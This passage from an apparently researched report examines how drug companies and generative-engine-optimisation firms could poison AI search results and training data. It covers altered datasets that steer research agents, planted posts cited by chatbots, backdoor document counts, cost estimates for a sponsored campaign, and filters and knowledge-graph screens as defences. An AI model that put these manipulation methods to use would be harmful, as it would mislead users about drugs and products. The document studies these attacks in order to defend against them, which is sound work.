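The models read the abstracts in their prompts, so this experiment is evidence about retrieval rather than training. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well handle spin better. The problem is still highly relevant to AI search, because the abstract is often the only part of an article that is free to read. The desvenlafaxine abstract, which omitted two failed trials, is the kind of text a search tool would find.

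### What models remember about retractions

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested what models had learned in training. Thelwall chose retracted articles that had attracted much attention online, to maximize the chance that the training data would mention the retractions. Journals had retracted all 161 articles before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

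Three open models, working without internet access, were given the title and abstract of each article and asked whether the journal had retracted it. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the 161 retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). The models tended to identify the same retractions, and all three missed 125 of them.

Even the correct answers often came with a wrong explanation. Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous paper on superconductivity to data fabrication and poor reproducibility, but according to the journal's notice, the paper had misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

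The wording of the question may have caused the test to underestimate what the models had learned about retractions. The prompt instructed them to answer from the title and abstract, and many replies stated that the text gave no sign of a retraction. Asking the models to recall information about an article from their training data might have produced better results.

The models rarely made the opposite mistake of describing an ordinary article as retracted. Thelwall also asked them about 34,070 ordinary articles, and they made this mistake 55 times with the full text and 28 times with just the title and abstract. In one case, a model made up a whole retraction notice, including references to the papers that the authors had supposedly copied.

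Three of the supposedly ordinary articles had been retracted, and their titles began with "RETRACTED:". When the models had the full text, they recognised this in eight of nine checks. Models will therefore probably notice a retraction when they look up a clearly marked copy, but probably not when they rely on their training. This fits Slocum's finding that telling a model it had learned something false barely weakened the belief.

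Most ghostwritten articles would be harder for a model to recognise than these, because few attract as much attention and most have not been retracted. The three models' training data could not have included the glyphosate review's retraction, which came more than a year after the data ended.

### Research agents and altered datasets

An AI research agent can search for data, run an analysis and write a report with little help. Gyevnár and colleagues tested whether someone could steer such agents by altering a public dataset. They used Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI on five topics, including discrimination in hiring and the safety of self-driving cars. For each topic, they made one dataset that contradicted the real findings and another that exaggerated them. They used three prompts and ran each combination of agent, dataset and prompt five times, for a total of 450 runs.

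Their changes were fairly simple. The real data on traffic stops by the Philadelphia police ended in mid-2018, so they invented records up to the end of 2024 that showed a trend in the rate at which police stopped Black drivers. They also gave every dataset a description that argued for the false conclusion. The researchers kept the datasets private to avoid misleading anyone, but made them appear public to the agents.

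The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84% of runs. They included the false findings in the final report without any caveat in 49.56% of runs, and with caveats or doubts in another 10%. The attack worked about equally well in both directions. Results differed more between the agents. Gemini CLI accepted the false findings in 62% of runs, Claude Code in 55% and Codex in 31%.

The agents flagged the manipulation in only 27 runs (6%), and in 23 of those they attributed the problem to an error in the methods or reporting. They sometimes attached credentials the dataset didn't have. One agent described it as preregistered, meaning the researchers had published their plan in advance, although nothing in the data or its description indicated this.

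Some of the descriptions attacked the original dataset's methods, and agents then sometimes questioned the real data while accepting the fake data. Koh's article for Wyeth had similarly encouraged human readers to doubt the unfavourable HERS trial by listing its supposed flaws.

When the prompt was a single neutral sentence, 61% of runs ended in a false conclusion, compared with 27% when it asked for a critical analysis and mentioned possible sources of bias. The drop was partly because agents were less likely to download the altered dataset, and mostly not because they got better at spotting manipulation. A more systematic audit of where the data came from prevented the manipulation from fully succeeding in any run.

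None of the topics was medical, and Gyevnár and colleagues say no one has yet observed the attack outside their experiment. The attack works through retrieval, but they note that AI companies might also collect altered datasets for training.

These three studies don't show whether models repeat the messages of ghostwritten articles, or whether they give less weight to a trial when the manufacturer paid for it. Yun's abstracts, for instance, didn't include the names of authors or journals. A researcher could test the effect of funding by giving a model the same abstract with different funding statements. Testing the effect of ghostwriting is harder, because a model might have learned a message such as "hormones protect the heart" from articles by honest researchers who made the same mistake.

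### Invented topics in AI search

AI search tools, such as Perplexity and ChatGPT's search feature, cite web pages in their answers. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an ordinary person could get a post into those answers. They used ten tools, four mainly for the English-language web and six mainly for the Chinese-language web.

The researchers first asked each tool 120 questions and recorded the sources it cited. The answers contained 17,211 citations, and each tool relied heavily on its own set of websites. For Baidu's Wenxin, the top 20 sites supplied 71% of citations. The researchers then tried to open accounts and publish on 22 platforms that the tools often cited, and found this fairly easy on 15 of them.

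Next, they posted articles on three topics: an invented concept, an opinion in an existing technology debate, and an invented product. Each article contained unusual phrases or numbers that the researchers could look for in later answers. The percentages below cover only the tools that cited a post, starting from the day each tool first cited one.

| Topic | Tools that cited a post within seven days | Answers that cited a post | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
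|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

Across all tools over the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. DeepSeek cited none of the posts. None of the four English-language tools cited the invented product, and only Perplexity cited the opinion.

In a follow-up to their study, Liu and colleagues tested ten more invented topics, including foods, places and shops. Nine of them appeared in answers, each from between three and eight tools, and 32% of all answers cited a post. In *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, a news report on the study, Southern (2026) wrote that topics other than the concept "mostly didn't land". That is fair for the opinion and the product, but not for the follow-up topics.

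The type of question may explain much of the difference. A search for an invented concept by name can find only the planted posts, while a search for which product to buy also finds pages about real products. Liu and colleagues caution that their topics differed in several ways, so they can't single out one cause. If competition from other pages is the main cause, a new drug's maker would find it fairly easy to influence answers about the drug itself, but harder to influence answers about the best treatment for a disease.

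Where a post appeared mattered more than how many posts there were. The researchers wrote five pairs of matching articles and put one of each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always showed up first. On the other sites, it took at least 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog were not cited within a week.

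Extra posts on a favoured site brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. A topic with one article on the Chinese portal Sohu received 24 citations, and a topic with 20 articles received 128.

Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, cited the invented concept the day after publication, while ChatGPT took several days. The researchers deleted their posts after 11 days. Citations then fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted posts when the test ended four days later.

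All of this happened through retrieval, and Liu and colleagues excluded training data from their study. They also avoided health topics for ethical reasons. An AI company might apply stricter rules to medical questions, so the success rates may not hold for drugs.

### What GEO firms sell

Companies can hire others to do this work. Liu and colleagues found 13 firms offering GEO or similar services, five aimed at English-speaking markets and eight at China. Entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. According to the study's detailed list, all 13 offered to produce content and ten offered to monitor AI answers, though the main text gives slightly different totals. Six of the Chinese firms also offered to spread content across outside websites. These are the firms' own claims, and nobody has checked how well most of the services work.

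The researchers did test one vendor. They posed as scientists who wanted more attention for a recent publication and bought the cheapest option, for $14. They made up the publication's subject, an imaging technique called PedoSAT, and measurements such as a resolution of 0.37 micrometres. The vendor confirmed the payment at 18:16 and had published 13 posts on five websites by 18:44. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the invented details.

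The vendor used accounts that had already posted about unrelated businesses. At about a dollar a post, the campaign cost far less than the $25,000 that DesignWrite charged Wyeth for a single article. But it was only one purchase, and the topic had no competition. A company would find it much harder to change what a chatbot tells people about a well-known drug.

Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation into the Chinese trade, describes a typical project. The firm and its client choose which chatbots to target and which likely customer questions to focus on. The firm then gathers material about the client, plans articles and decides where to publish them. It asks the chatbots the same questions before and after publication. The project has met its basic goal if the brand was missing from the first answers but appears in the later ones with the intended description.

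Wang Dingtao, who follows the business for an industry association in Beijing, told the newspaper that many clients are small or new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns. Makers of health products, physiotherapy devices and cosmetics are also eager clients, because their profit margins are high and their industry standards are less developed. An employee of one GEO firm said it pays for articles on news sites, which carry more weight with the models, and uses cheaper personal accounts for material news sites would reject.

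A model's answer can draw on what a search finds or on what the model learned in training, so GEO does not always work through search. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) separates the two sources by also questioning the models with search turned off. In a market of small vendors, the models had learned little about the brands, and a brand had a stable place in the answers only when the search found evidence about it. Small companies therefore have a strong reason to concentrate on retrieval. A famous drug is different because a model will already have learned a good deal about it.

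### Peptide sellers on Reddit

The case closest to drug marketing involves Reddit. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that sellers of peptides and hormone replacement therapy had been secretly promoting their products in r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs. Companies sell many peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, for unapproved uses or on a grey market.

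In late May 2026 the forum's volunteer moderators announced a ban on new posts about both subjects. They wrote that AI search engines increasingly take answers from Reddit and that "companies are using us for AEO" (answer engine optimisation, another name for GEO). They also said that a surge of interest in peptides and large numbers of AI-written posts had lowered the quality of discussion.

Reddit is an obvious target. Liu and colleagues found that Google AI and Grok both cited it more than any other site, although its strict community rules make posting there harder than on most of the platforms they tried. Koebler later covered research suggesting that as few as 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could get AI agents to produce spam or scam content fairly consistently.

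The moderators can see the posts and the accounts behind them, so they are well placed to recognise a campaign. But they can't see who paid for a post, and an enthusiastic customer can sound much like a hired promoter. They also don't establish whether the posts changed any chatbot's answers. They describe an attempt to influence AI search, which relies on retrieval. Reddit threads might also enter training data later, but the moderators did not accuse the sellers of planning that.

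Wyeth had also sold hormone therapy, though on a biohacker forum the term may often mean testosterone. The methods have less in common, since Wyeth wanted a professor's name and a journal's approval, while the peptide sellers apparently wanted to look like ordinary users.

### A wristband that did not exist

On 15 March each year, Chinese state television broadcasts a programme that exposes companies that cheat consumers. In 2026 one of its targets was GEO. Beijing Youth Daily describes how someone entered details of an invented smart wristband into a GEO program, which wrote several promotional articles and posted them online. When users then asked for a health wristband, some chatbots included the invented one in their recommendations. DoNews' *直击315* (2026) identifies the program as the Liqing GEO system and the wristband as the Apollo-9.

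The wristband was a demonstration, but the newspaper also reports real marketing. Fake reviews influenced people who were choosing a coffee machine. Promoters invented experts and presented them as doctors from China's top-ranked hospitals. A little-known brand of baijiu, a Chinese spirit, published articles on small websites claiming it had outscored famous brands such as Moutai, and several chatbots then put it in their top ten.

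The invented doctors are a cruder version of the named author. Some of Wyeth's named authors asked for changes, which an invented doctor can't do, but a reader who looks up an invented doctor's name may discover the fraud.

Information about the wristband almost certainly reached the chatbots through retrieval, because they recommended it too soon after the articles appeared for anyone to have trained a new model on them. Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at a Chinese government research institute, told the newspaper that the model is usually drawing on reference material someone else has supplied, and has not itself been "brainwashed".

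DoNews reported that in tests after the broadcast, several models recognised that the wristband was fake, but Alibaba's Qwen declined to answer and DeepSeek failed. By then, a search would also have found news about the deception. Warnings can apparently reach an AI search tool quickly, whereas the glyphosate review stayed in its journal without a warning for eight years after the emails came out.

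The trade continued. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the publicity had made more people aware of GEO and that firms had changed how they described it. They now offered to improve "the accuracy" of a model's knowledge of a brand, rather than promising to influence its answers.

China's internet regulator has since made "AI data poisoning" a priority in an enforcement campaign. On 17 October DeepSeek announced that its new search service would filter out GEO manipulation. Commenting on the announcement in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, Xun Kong (2026) points out that a promise to filter manipulation doesn't guarantee the ability to recognise all of it.

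### Publicity, hidden promotion and false content

Much of what people call GEO is ordinary publicity. A drug company that puts accurate trial results and prescribing information on its own website, in a form that software can read easily, deceives nobody. Readers can see where the information came from, and a chatbot can cite it. Monitoring chatbots' answers about a drug is also harmless, and could help a company find dangerous errors.

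Hidden promotion is different even if every statement is true. The peptide sellers' posts, as the moderators describe them, were hidden promotion. Some may have been accurate, but readers took them for the views of people with nothing to sell. False content includes the invented doctors and the baijiu brand's baseless scores.

False content can also come from someone with no product to sell. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used Google's AI summaries to pass himself off as a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Those summaries draw on search results, so this was also a case of retrieval.

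Fu Zhong, a former Chinese prosecutor, told Beijing Youth Daily that the test for "poisoning" should be whether the content contains untrue information, whether flattering or hostile. That test would cover the wristband and the invented doctors but miss most of what Wyeth did, because Wyeth deceived readers mainly about who had written the articles.

Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association mentioned broader laws. China's advertising law also covers advertisements that people cannot recognise as such and the use of someone else's name without permission. The rule on unrecognisable advertisements would fit undisclosed posts and perhaps ghostwritten reviews. The rule on names would not help much with ghostwriting, because the professors agreed to lend theirs.

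Zhang also described what he calls "AI bleaching", in which a company produces large amounts of favourable content so that chatbots will put it ahead of bad news about the brand. A drug company could do this after a failed trial. Parke-Davis tried to delay an unfavourable gabapentin paper, but a company using this method would not need to control publication of the trial if it could produce enough favourable text about the drug.

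### No documented attack on pretraining by a drug company

None of these cases shows a drug company trying to influence pretraining. The sellers on Reddit come closest to being drug companies, but the accusation against them concerns AI search. The Chinese examples involve consumer goods, and researchers ran the controlled tests.

GEO firms have a commercial incentive to target retrieval rather than training, because they can show a client within days that a chatbot has started recommending a brand it did not mention before. An attempt to influence training might take a year to show results, if it ever did, and the client could not easily tell whether the firm's articles had caused them. A large drug company could wait that long, but it would face the same uncertainty.

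The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Wyeth's plans became public only because patients sued, and a company's plans to influence a language model would be at least as hard to discover from outside. Lian notes that each article in a campaign may look like normal promotion, and that a chatbot's answers change from day to day, so investigators struggle even to reproduce the effect.

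Companies could also affect training without meaning to. Lian warns of what he calls "synthetic consensus", in which AI-written promotion goes online, other systems retrieve and cite it, and developers later train new models on the results. Many sources then appear to agree, although their content all comes from the same material.

Researchers could check whether this happens by asking future models about the PedoSAT technique with search turned off. Liu and colleagues did not control the vendor's accounts, so they could only ask for the 13 posts to be deleted, and copies may survive in web archives. A model that described the technique as real and gave its invented resolution of 0.37 micrometres would probably have learned about it from the $14 marketing campaign.

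## The commercial sponsor and the lone attacker compared

Researchers who study data poisoning usually assume an attacker with little money and no reputation. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe a "relatively unskilled, low-resource adversary" who can change what a few web addresses return and has no inside knowledge of the dataset. Many image datasets are only lists of addresses, so users later download each picture from whoever then owns its address. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of either of two popular image datasets. To poison text, the attacker would edit a Wikipedia page just before a scheduled copy of the site reached it, so the copy would keep the edit even if a moderator soon removed it from the site. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack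 on a dataset of this size.

Later studies assume a similar attacker. Souly and colleagues, who planted backdoors with 250 documents, imagine a person who can insert a fixed number of documents with any content and wants the model to behave normally until the trigger appears. Graf and colleagues imagine one person who runs automated accounts and can comment on web pages like anyone else, but doesn't know which pages a developer will collect.

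These assumptions are sensible for security research, because if a weak attacker can succeed, a stronger one presumably can too. But besides having more money than the lone attacker, a drug company has a different aim and can publish text in places the lone attacker can't.

### The two attackers

The sponsor in this table is a hypothetical company that combines features of the companies in the court records and now wants to influence models as well as doctors.

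| | Lone attacker | Commercial sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Usually a backdoor or a plainly false claim | Favourable answers to ordinary questions about a product |
| Budget | As little as $60 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million |
| Time horizon | Until the next crawl or snapshot | Years, often as long as a patent lasts |
| Access to trusted outlets | Little, perhaps a few minutes on Wikipedia | Journals, supplements and conferences, through professors |
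| Truthfulness of the text | False or meaningless | Often accurate, but one-sided |
| Concealment | Hides the text or its trigger | Publishes the text and hides who planned or wrote it |
| Legal exposure | Low if nobody can identify the person | High for unlawful sales or injuries, low for false authorship |
| Response to discovery | Abandons the accounts and starts again | Defends the article and commissions more |

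The difference in concealment affects which checks could work. To catch swapped images, Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing each download with the file that the dataset's makers first saw. A ghostwritten review would pass that check because nobody has changed it since publication.

A sponsor has more to lose in court than a lone attacker, since it has a known address and a lot of money. But publishing in journals gave sponsors some protection. Fugh-Berman quotes an industry article that recommends peer-reviewed publications to drug companies as "shelter from often-stormy regulatory waters".

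Souly and colleagues think publicity about poisoning helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to choose the planted documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. That is true of an attacker who gets one chance, but a sponsor that publishes for years can read the criticism and adjust, as Wyeth did when it switched to the topics of skin and quality of life after the WHI trial. The named authors may also sincerely defend an exposed article, as Eden did.

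The articles in the court records are ordinary bias, which every corpus contains, rather than an attack, because nobody wrote them for a language model. But a sponsor who wanted to influence models could commission exactly the same text, so a developer couldn't tell bias from attack by reading the corpus. The difference would show only over time, because only a deliberate sponsor can notice that researchers are correcting for the bias and change the message in response.

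### How large a campaign would be

A rough calculation of scale needs four assumptions:

- The sponsor publishes 50 articles, about as many as DesignWrite said it had produced for Wyeth.
- Each article is 7,000 tokens long.
- The training corpus contains 10 trillion tokens.
- Every article enters the corpus exactly once.

The campaign then amounts to

50 × 7,000 = 350,000 tokens

350,000 / 10,000,000,000,000 = 0.0000035% of the corpus

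This rate is nearly 300 times lower than the 0.001% at which Alber and colleagues' fake medical articles made models more harmful. To reach 0.001%, the sponsor would need about 14,300 articles, which would cost $357 million at $25,000 each. DesignWrite claimed credit on its website for 500 clinical papers in 12 years, across all its clients.

By that measure the campaign looks hopeless, but other measures give different answers.

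| Measure | Amount used in an experiment | Amount in the 50 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all training tokens | 0.001%, for harmful medical text | 0.0000035% |
| Tokens needed for a backdoor | 420,000 | 350,000 |
| Tokens needed to implant a false fact late in training | 1 million to 5 million | 350,000 |
| Share of the text on the subject | 50%, for about three in ten answers to match the false version | 33%, if 100 similar independent reviews exist |

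The last row depends entirely on the number of independent reviews, which is invented here. Real shares can be as high. In *Ghost Management*, Sismondo (2007) searched Medline, a large index of medical articles, and found 479 articles from 1998 to 2000 with sertraline as a keyword and 211 with it in the title. The 85 manuscripts on the Pfizer contractor's list would be 18% of the larger number and 40% of the smaller. These percentages are rough, since some of the 85 may have been published later or not at all.

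Most of a 10-trillion-token corpus has nothing to do with progestins and breast cancer. Adding more recipes and football reports shouldn't do much to weaken the influence of a sponsored review on that subject, because they don't contradict it. The common argument that a large corpus will dilute planted text is a good one for subjects that already have plenty of independent coverage.

Chinese state media provide an example of this difference between a whole corpus and one subject. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese government had scripted or that an official study app had distributed, then searched for matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus. They found matches in 1.64% of all the documents, but in 3.28% to 23.98% of those that mentioned particular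 political leaders and institutions.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's beliefs depend mainly on the number of planted documents or on their share of the text about a subject. For backdoors, the number seems to matter more. In one experiment from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, researchers taught a model with 8 billion parameters 40 false facts and varied the number of documents about each. The belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500, so the last 400 documents added very little. The experiment by Churina and colleagues can't settle the question, because the number of false statements rose along with their share.

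For a drug, the share of articles that are sponsored seems more likely to matter than their number, because independent articles can contradict them. To test this, researchers could keep the number of sponsored articles at 50 while varying the number of independent ones from 20 to 2,000, and then increase both groups in the same proportion.

### What 250 documents would cost

At DesignWrite's later price of $25,000 an article, 250 articles would cost $6.25 million. Journals would reject some of them. Sismondo reports that another contractor, Complete Healthcare Communications, claimed to have submitted more than 500 manuscripts with an acceptance rate of 80%. At that rate, a sponsor would need about 313 manuscripts to publish 250, which would raise the cost to about $7.8 million.

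Somebody who wants *n* comments in a corpus has to try *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the inclusion probability. With Graf and colleagues' estimate of 0.13%, 250 comments would take

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts

Graf and colleagues don't give a cost per attempt. The Chinese GEO vendor charged roughly a dollar per post, and at that rate the attempts would cost about $190,000. A person with their own software would probably pay far less.

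But 250 articles of 7,000 tokens each contain 1.75 million tokens, while 250 comments contain only 12,500 if each has about 50. To supply as much text as the articles, the commenter would need to get 35,000 comments into the corpus, which would take about 27 million attempts. At a dollar per attempt, that would cost more than four times as much as the articles. So comments are much cheaper if the attack depends on the number of documents, but perhaps not if it depends on the amount of text.

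AI could make the commercial sponsor's method look obsolete, since it can now write the text for almost nothing. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that malicious authors can use language models to produce poisoned content on a large scale with little effort, and that models, unlike people, don't get bored by repetitive or obviously fabricated text. Slocum and colleagues also found that their false documents worked about as well without respected names. If a developer trains on almost anything a crawler finds, cheap text may well be better value.

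However, AI also makes drafting cheaper for the sponsor, and it can't give an outsider the sponsor's exclusive trial data or a professor's consent. A drug company also has reason to pay for a review to persuade doctors. If that alone is worth $25,000, any influence on language models costs the company nothing extra.

### The subjects and texts a sponsor would choose

A sponsor who wanted to influence models would do best with a narrow subject, such as a new drug or a rare side effect, where a few dozen articles could make up much of the literature. Graf and colleagues note that smaller languages are also easier to saturate.

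However, when Churina and colleagues trained models on several facts with equal exposure to each, the models' beliefs about common, concrete facts shifted more than their beliefs about specialised or time-specific ones. If that holds for medicine, a narrow subject would have less competing text, but each planted article might also have less effect.

The text should be plausible, and much of it can be true. Slocum and colleagues needed fewer documents to implant plausible facts than outlandish ones. Training repeatedly on a smaller set of documents also worked well for the more plausible facts.

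Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested how far true statements alone can mislead models. Their process resembled a small publication plan, with the work divided among three AI roles. A Writer gathered true fragments related to a rumour, an Editor arranged them into a series of social media posts, and a Director checked the posts against the sources and asked for revisions. None of the posts stated the rumour as fact.

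One series of posts about the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene early on and later reported his death. A model that read the posts accepted that he was the first victim, though the posts did not establish this. Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of such unsupported claims. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full process succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single AI working from one prompt, so planning and revision evidently helped a great deal. But the models read the posts in their prompts, so the result may not carry over to models trained on such posts.

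Using real authors would help a sponsor avoid detection. If one account posts the same message 50 times, a developer can look for the duplicates and remove them, but 50 reviews by different professors in different journals look like a consensus among researchers.

Other scientists would then repeat the message without being paid. *Characteristics Associated with Citation Rate of the Medical Literature* (Kulkarni, Busse and Shams, 2007) examined 328 articles from three leading medical journals and found that those with both industry funding and a result favouring the industry tended to attract more citations. The articles on Pfizer's sertraline list averaged about 20 citations. If each of the sponsor's 50 articles did as well, up to 1,000 further documents would mention them, though some would cite them only to disagree. Chinese state media also spread widely, with only 12% of the matching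 documents in CulturaX coming from a known government or news site.

### The same error in many models

Developers who want a model to answer medical questions will mostly train it on the same literature, so one campaign could cause the same mistake in competing models. A user who checked one chatbot's answer against another's would then find that they agreed, and a researcher who looked for poisoning by comparing models could miss it.

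Models already share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they were guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), when models judge other models' answers, judges from different companies share about as many errors as judges from the same company.

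Taking a vote among several models may therefore achieve little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

A similar problem occurs with medical questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight answers to each question. On three sets of medical questions, all eight agreed more than half the time, and between 13.4% and 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

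Shared training data is only one possible cause of the errors models have in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping data, similar tuning and similar designs as possible explanations. None of these studies traced a shared error to a particular document, so they don't show that a sponsor could cause one.

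### Governments and hazards

The most serious uses of this method might have nothing to do with drugs. A government could shape how models describe its conduct, and Waight and colleagues present evidence that this already happens, though probably by accident. They gave Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, extra pretraining on state-scripted Chinese news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

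The effect remained after ordinary tuning, unlike most of the product preferences that Graf and colleagues planted. However, Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text before, so there was little to offset the articles, and the tuning was in English rather than Chinese.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. On the study's companion website, Waight and colleagues describe a blind test in which nine people compared models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of these findings could have a more innocent explanation, but think state media best explain them all.

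They call the process "conceptually similar to training data poisoning", although it need not be deliberate. They say their argument about making text easily available also applies to companies. A state can censor critical articles as well as publish its own, much as a drug company can withhold unfavourable trials. Most companies cannot censor what other people write.

The manufacturer of a pesticide or other potentially hazardous chemical may have done many of the safety tests itself. The glyphosate review relied on unpublished Monsanto studies for its conclusions on cancer. A manufacturer that wanted models to play down a risk could use much the same methods as a drug sponsor. It would be most likely to succeed if few outsiders had studied the hazard, or if the harm took decades to become visible.

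The method would be much less useful to a saboteur. Someone who wanted a model to give dangerous instructions on a particular day would need the model to produce a specific false answer, and a backdoor would do that better. Journal articles take months to publish and longer to reach a model, and reviewers would probably notice instructions that contradicted standard textbooks.

### Rival companies and stronger models

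Drug companies compete, so their biases about which drug is better might cancel out. Wyeth's articles criticised raloxifene, for example, and raloxifene's manufacturer had a commercial reason to reply. Hearing from both sides could help a model compare two heavily promoted drugs. But companies that sell the same type of drug also share an interest in making the whole class look effective. A model might rank the 12 antidepressants in Turner's 2008 study correctly and still overestimate every one of them. Old, cheap drugs and non-drug treatments often have no wealthy company to promote them.

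How likely errors are to cancel also depends on whether they follow a pattern, as in Krestnikov's mathematics experiments. In a further test, he trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and changed how the wrong answer to each problem in the corpus was chosen. When the models could learn the pattern behind that choice, the share of probability on correct answers fell from 5 points above the level expected from copying the data to 7 points below it. The correct answer was still more likely than the particular wrong one.

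A more capable model might detect problems that doctors missed, for instance by comparing Wyeth's reviews on breast cancer and heart disease and finding the double standard. Tests of whether models do this have been discouraging so far, though few used today's best models.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests whether models learn to distinguish what is true from what merely sounds true, using surprising facts such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Models switched back and forth during pretraining rather than improving steadily. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote among five copies of a model still accepted more than half of the rumours, as did a further model that reviewed the copies' reports.

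Giving models better evidence helps. In *Unanimously Wrong*, a model shown documents that contradicted its unanimous answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong ones and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. Just telling it to play devil's advocate changed none. But even with the documents, the model kept most of its wrong answers, and such documents can't include trials that the sponsor never published.

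### Campaigns that nobody exposed

The court records cover only companies that got caught, which is a serious reason not to treat them as typical. Sismondo agrees that exposés can't show how common these campaigns are, so he also searched the web for firms selling the service. In six hours, he found 23 that offered publication planning or something similar. Pfizer's contractor for sertraline was not among them. His search shows that a market existed, but not how many of the firms' clients hid their role.

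A few well-documented campaigns are enough to show that a company could corrupt the medical literature, which matters more for a threat model than how common the practice was. But the record may make the method look more effective than it was, because campaigns that failed to sell a drug had fewer buyers to harm and probably led to fewer lawsuits. A sponsor today can also read the court documents from past cases, and would presumably put less in writing.

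## Defences and what they would catch

Most defences against data poisoning look for text that is false, garbled or duplicated, so they are better suited to catching a lone attacker than a commercial sponsor. A ghostwritten review whose sentences are mostly accurate, like many of Wyeth's, is harder to catch, and so is a failed trial that its sponsor never published.

### Filters and deduplication

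The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed most planted comments, but mainly because the comments were on low-quality pages. Of the pages that still contained a planted comment after text extraction, 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and similar features. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the pages that passed both stages also passed the quality classifier. Adding a filter for duplicate documents made no difference.

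A ghostwritten review would probably pass all of these. Deduplication might catch the papers that Gerald Burr of Wyeth wanted new authors to rework from old drafts, but only if a developer set it to remove close paraphrases as well as exact copies. That setting would also remove legitimate articles that describe the same trial in similar words.

A filter could also look for untrustworthy papers. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, trained a model to predict whether a journal would retract a biomedical article, using its title, abstract and details of its authors and journal. Its average F1 score was 76.2 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of bad articles that a system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.) Predictions improved when the model was given information on how well cited the authors were and how highly the journal ranked. A sponsor could therefore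 make a ghostwritten review look safer by putting a famous professor's name on it and publishing it in a good journal. The model also learned from past retractions, and journals have seldom retracted ghostwritten articles.

No filter can find a withheld trial, because there is no document to score.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers instead of its training data. Their screen uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical relationships like the one Yang, Xu and colleagues poisoned with fake abstracts. Software picks out the relationships in an answer, such as "this drug treats that disease", looks for them in the graph, and flags the answer if it finds no match. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, the screen runs on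 ordinary computers in close to real time and works with any model.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Those two numbers determine its precision, the share of flags that were correct:

precision = (F1 × share caught) / (2 × share caught − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. The proportion would be much higher in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer. If half the passages in the test were harmful, the screen flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if 1% of a chatbot's answers were harmful, 10,000 answers would produce about 92 correct flags and more than 2,200 false ones.

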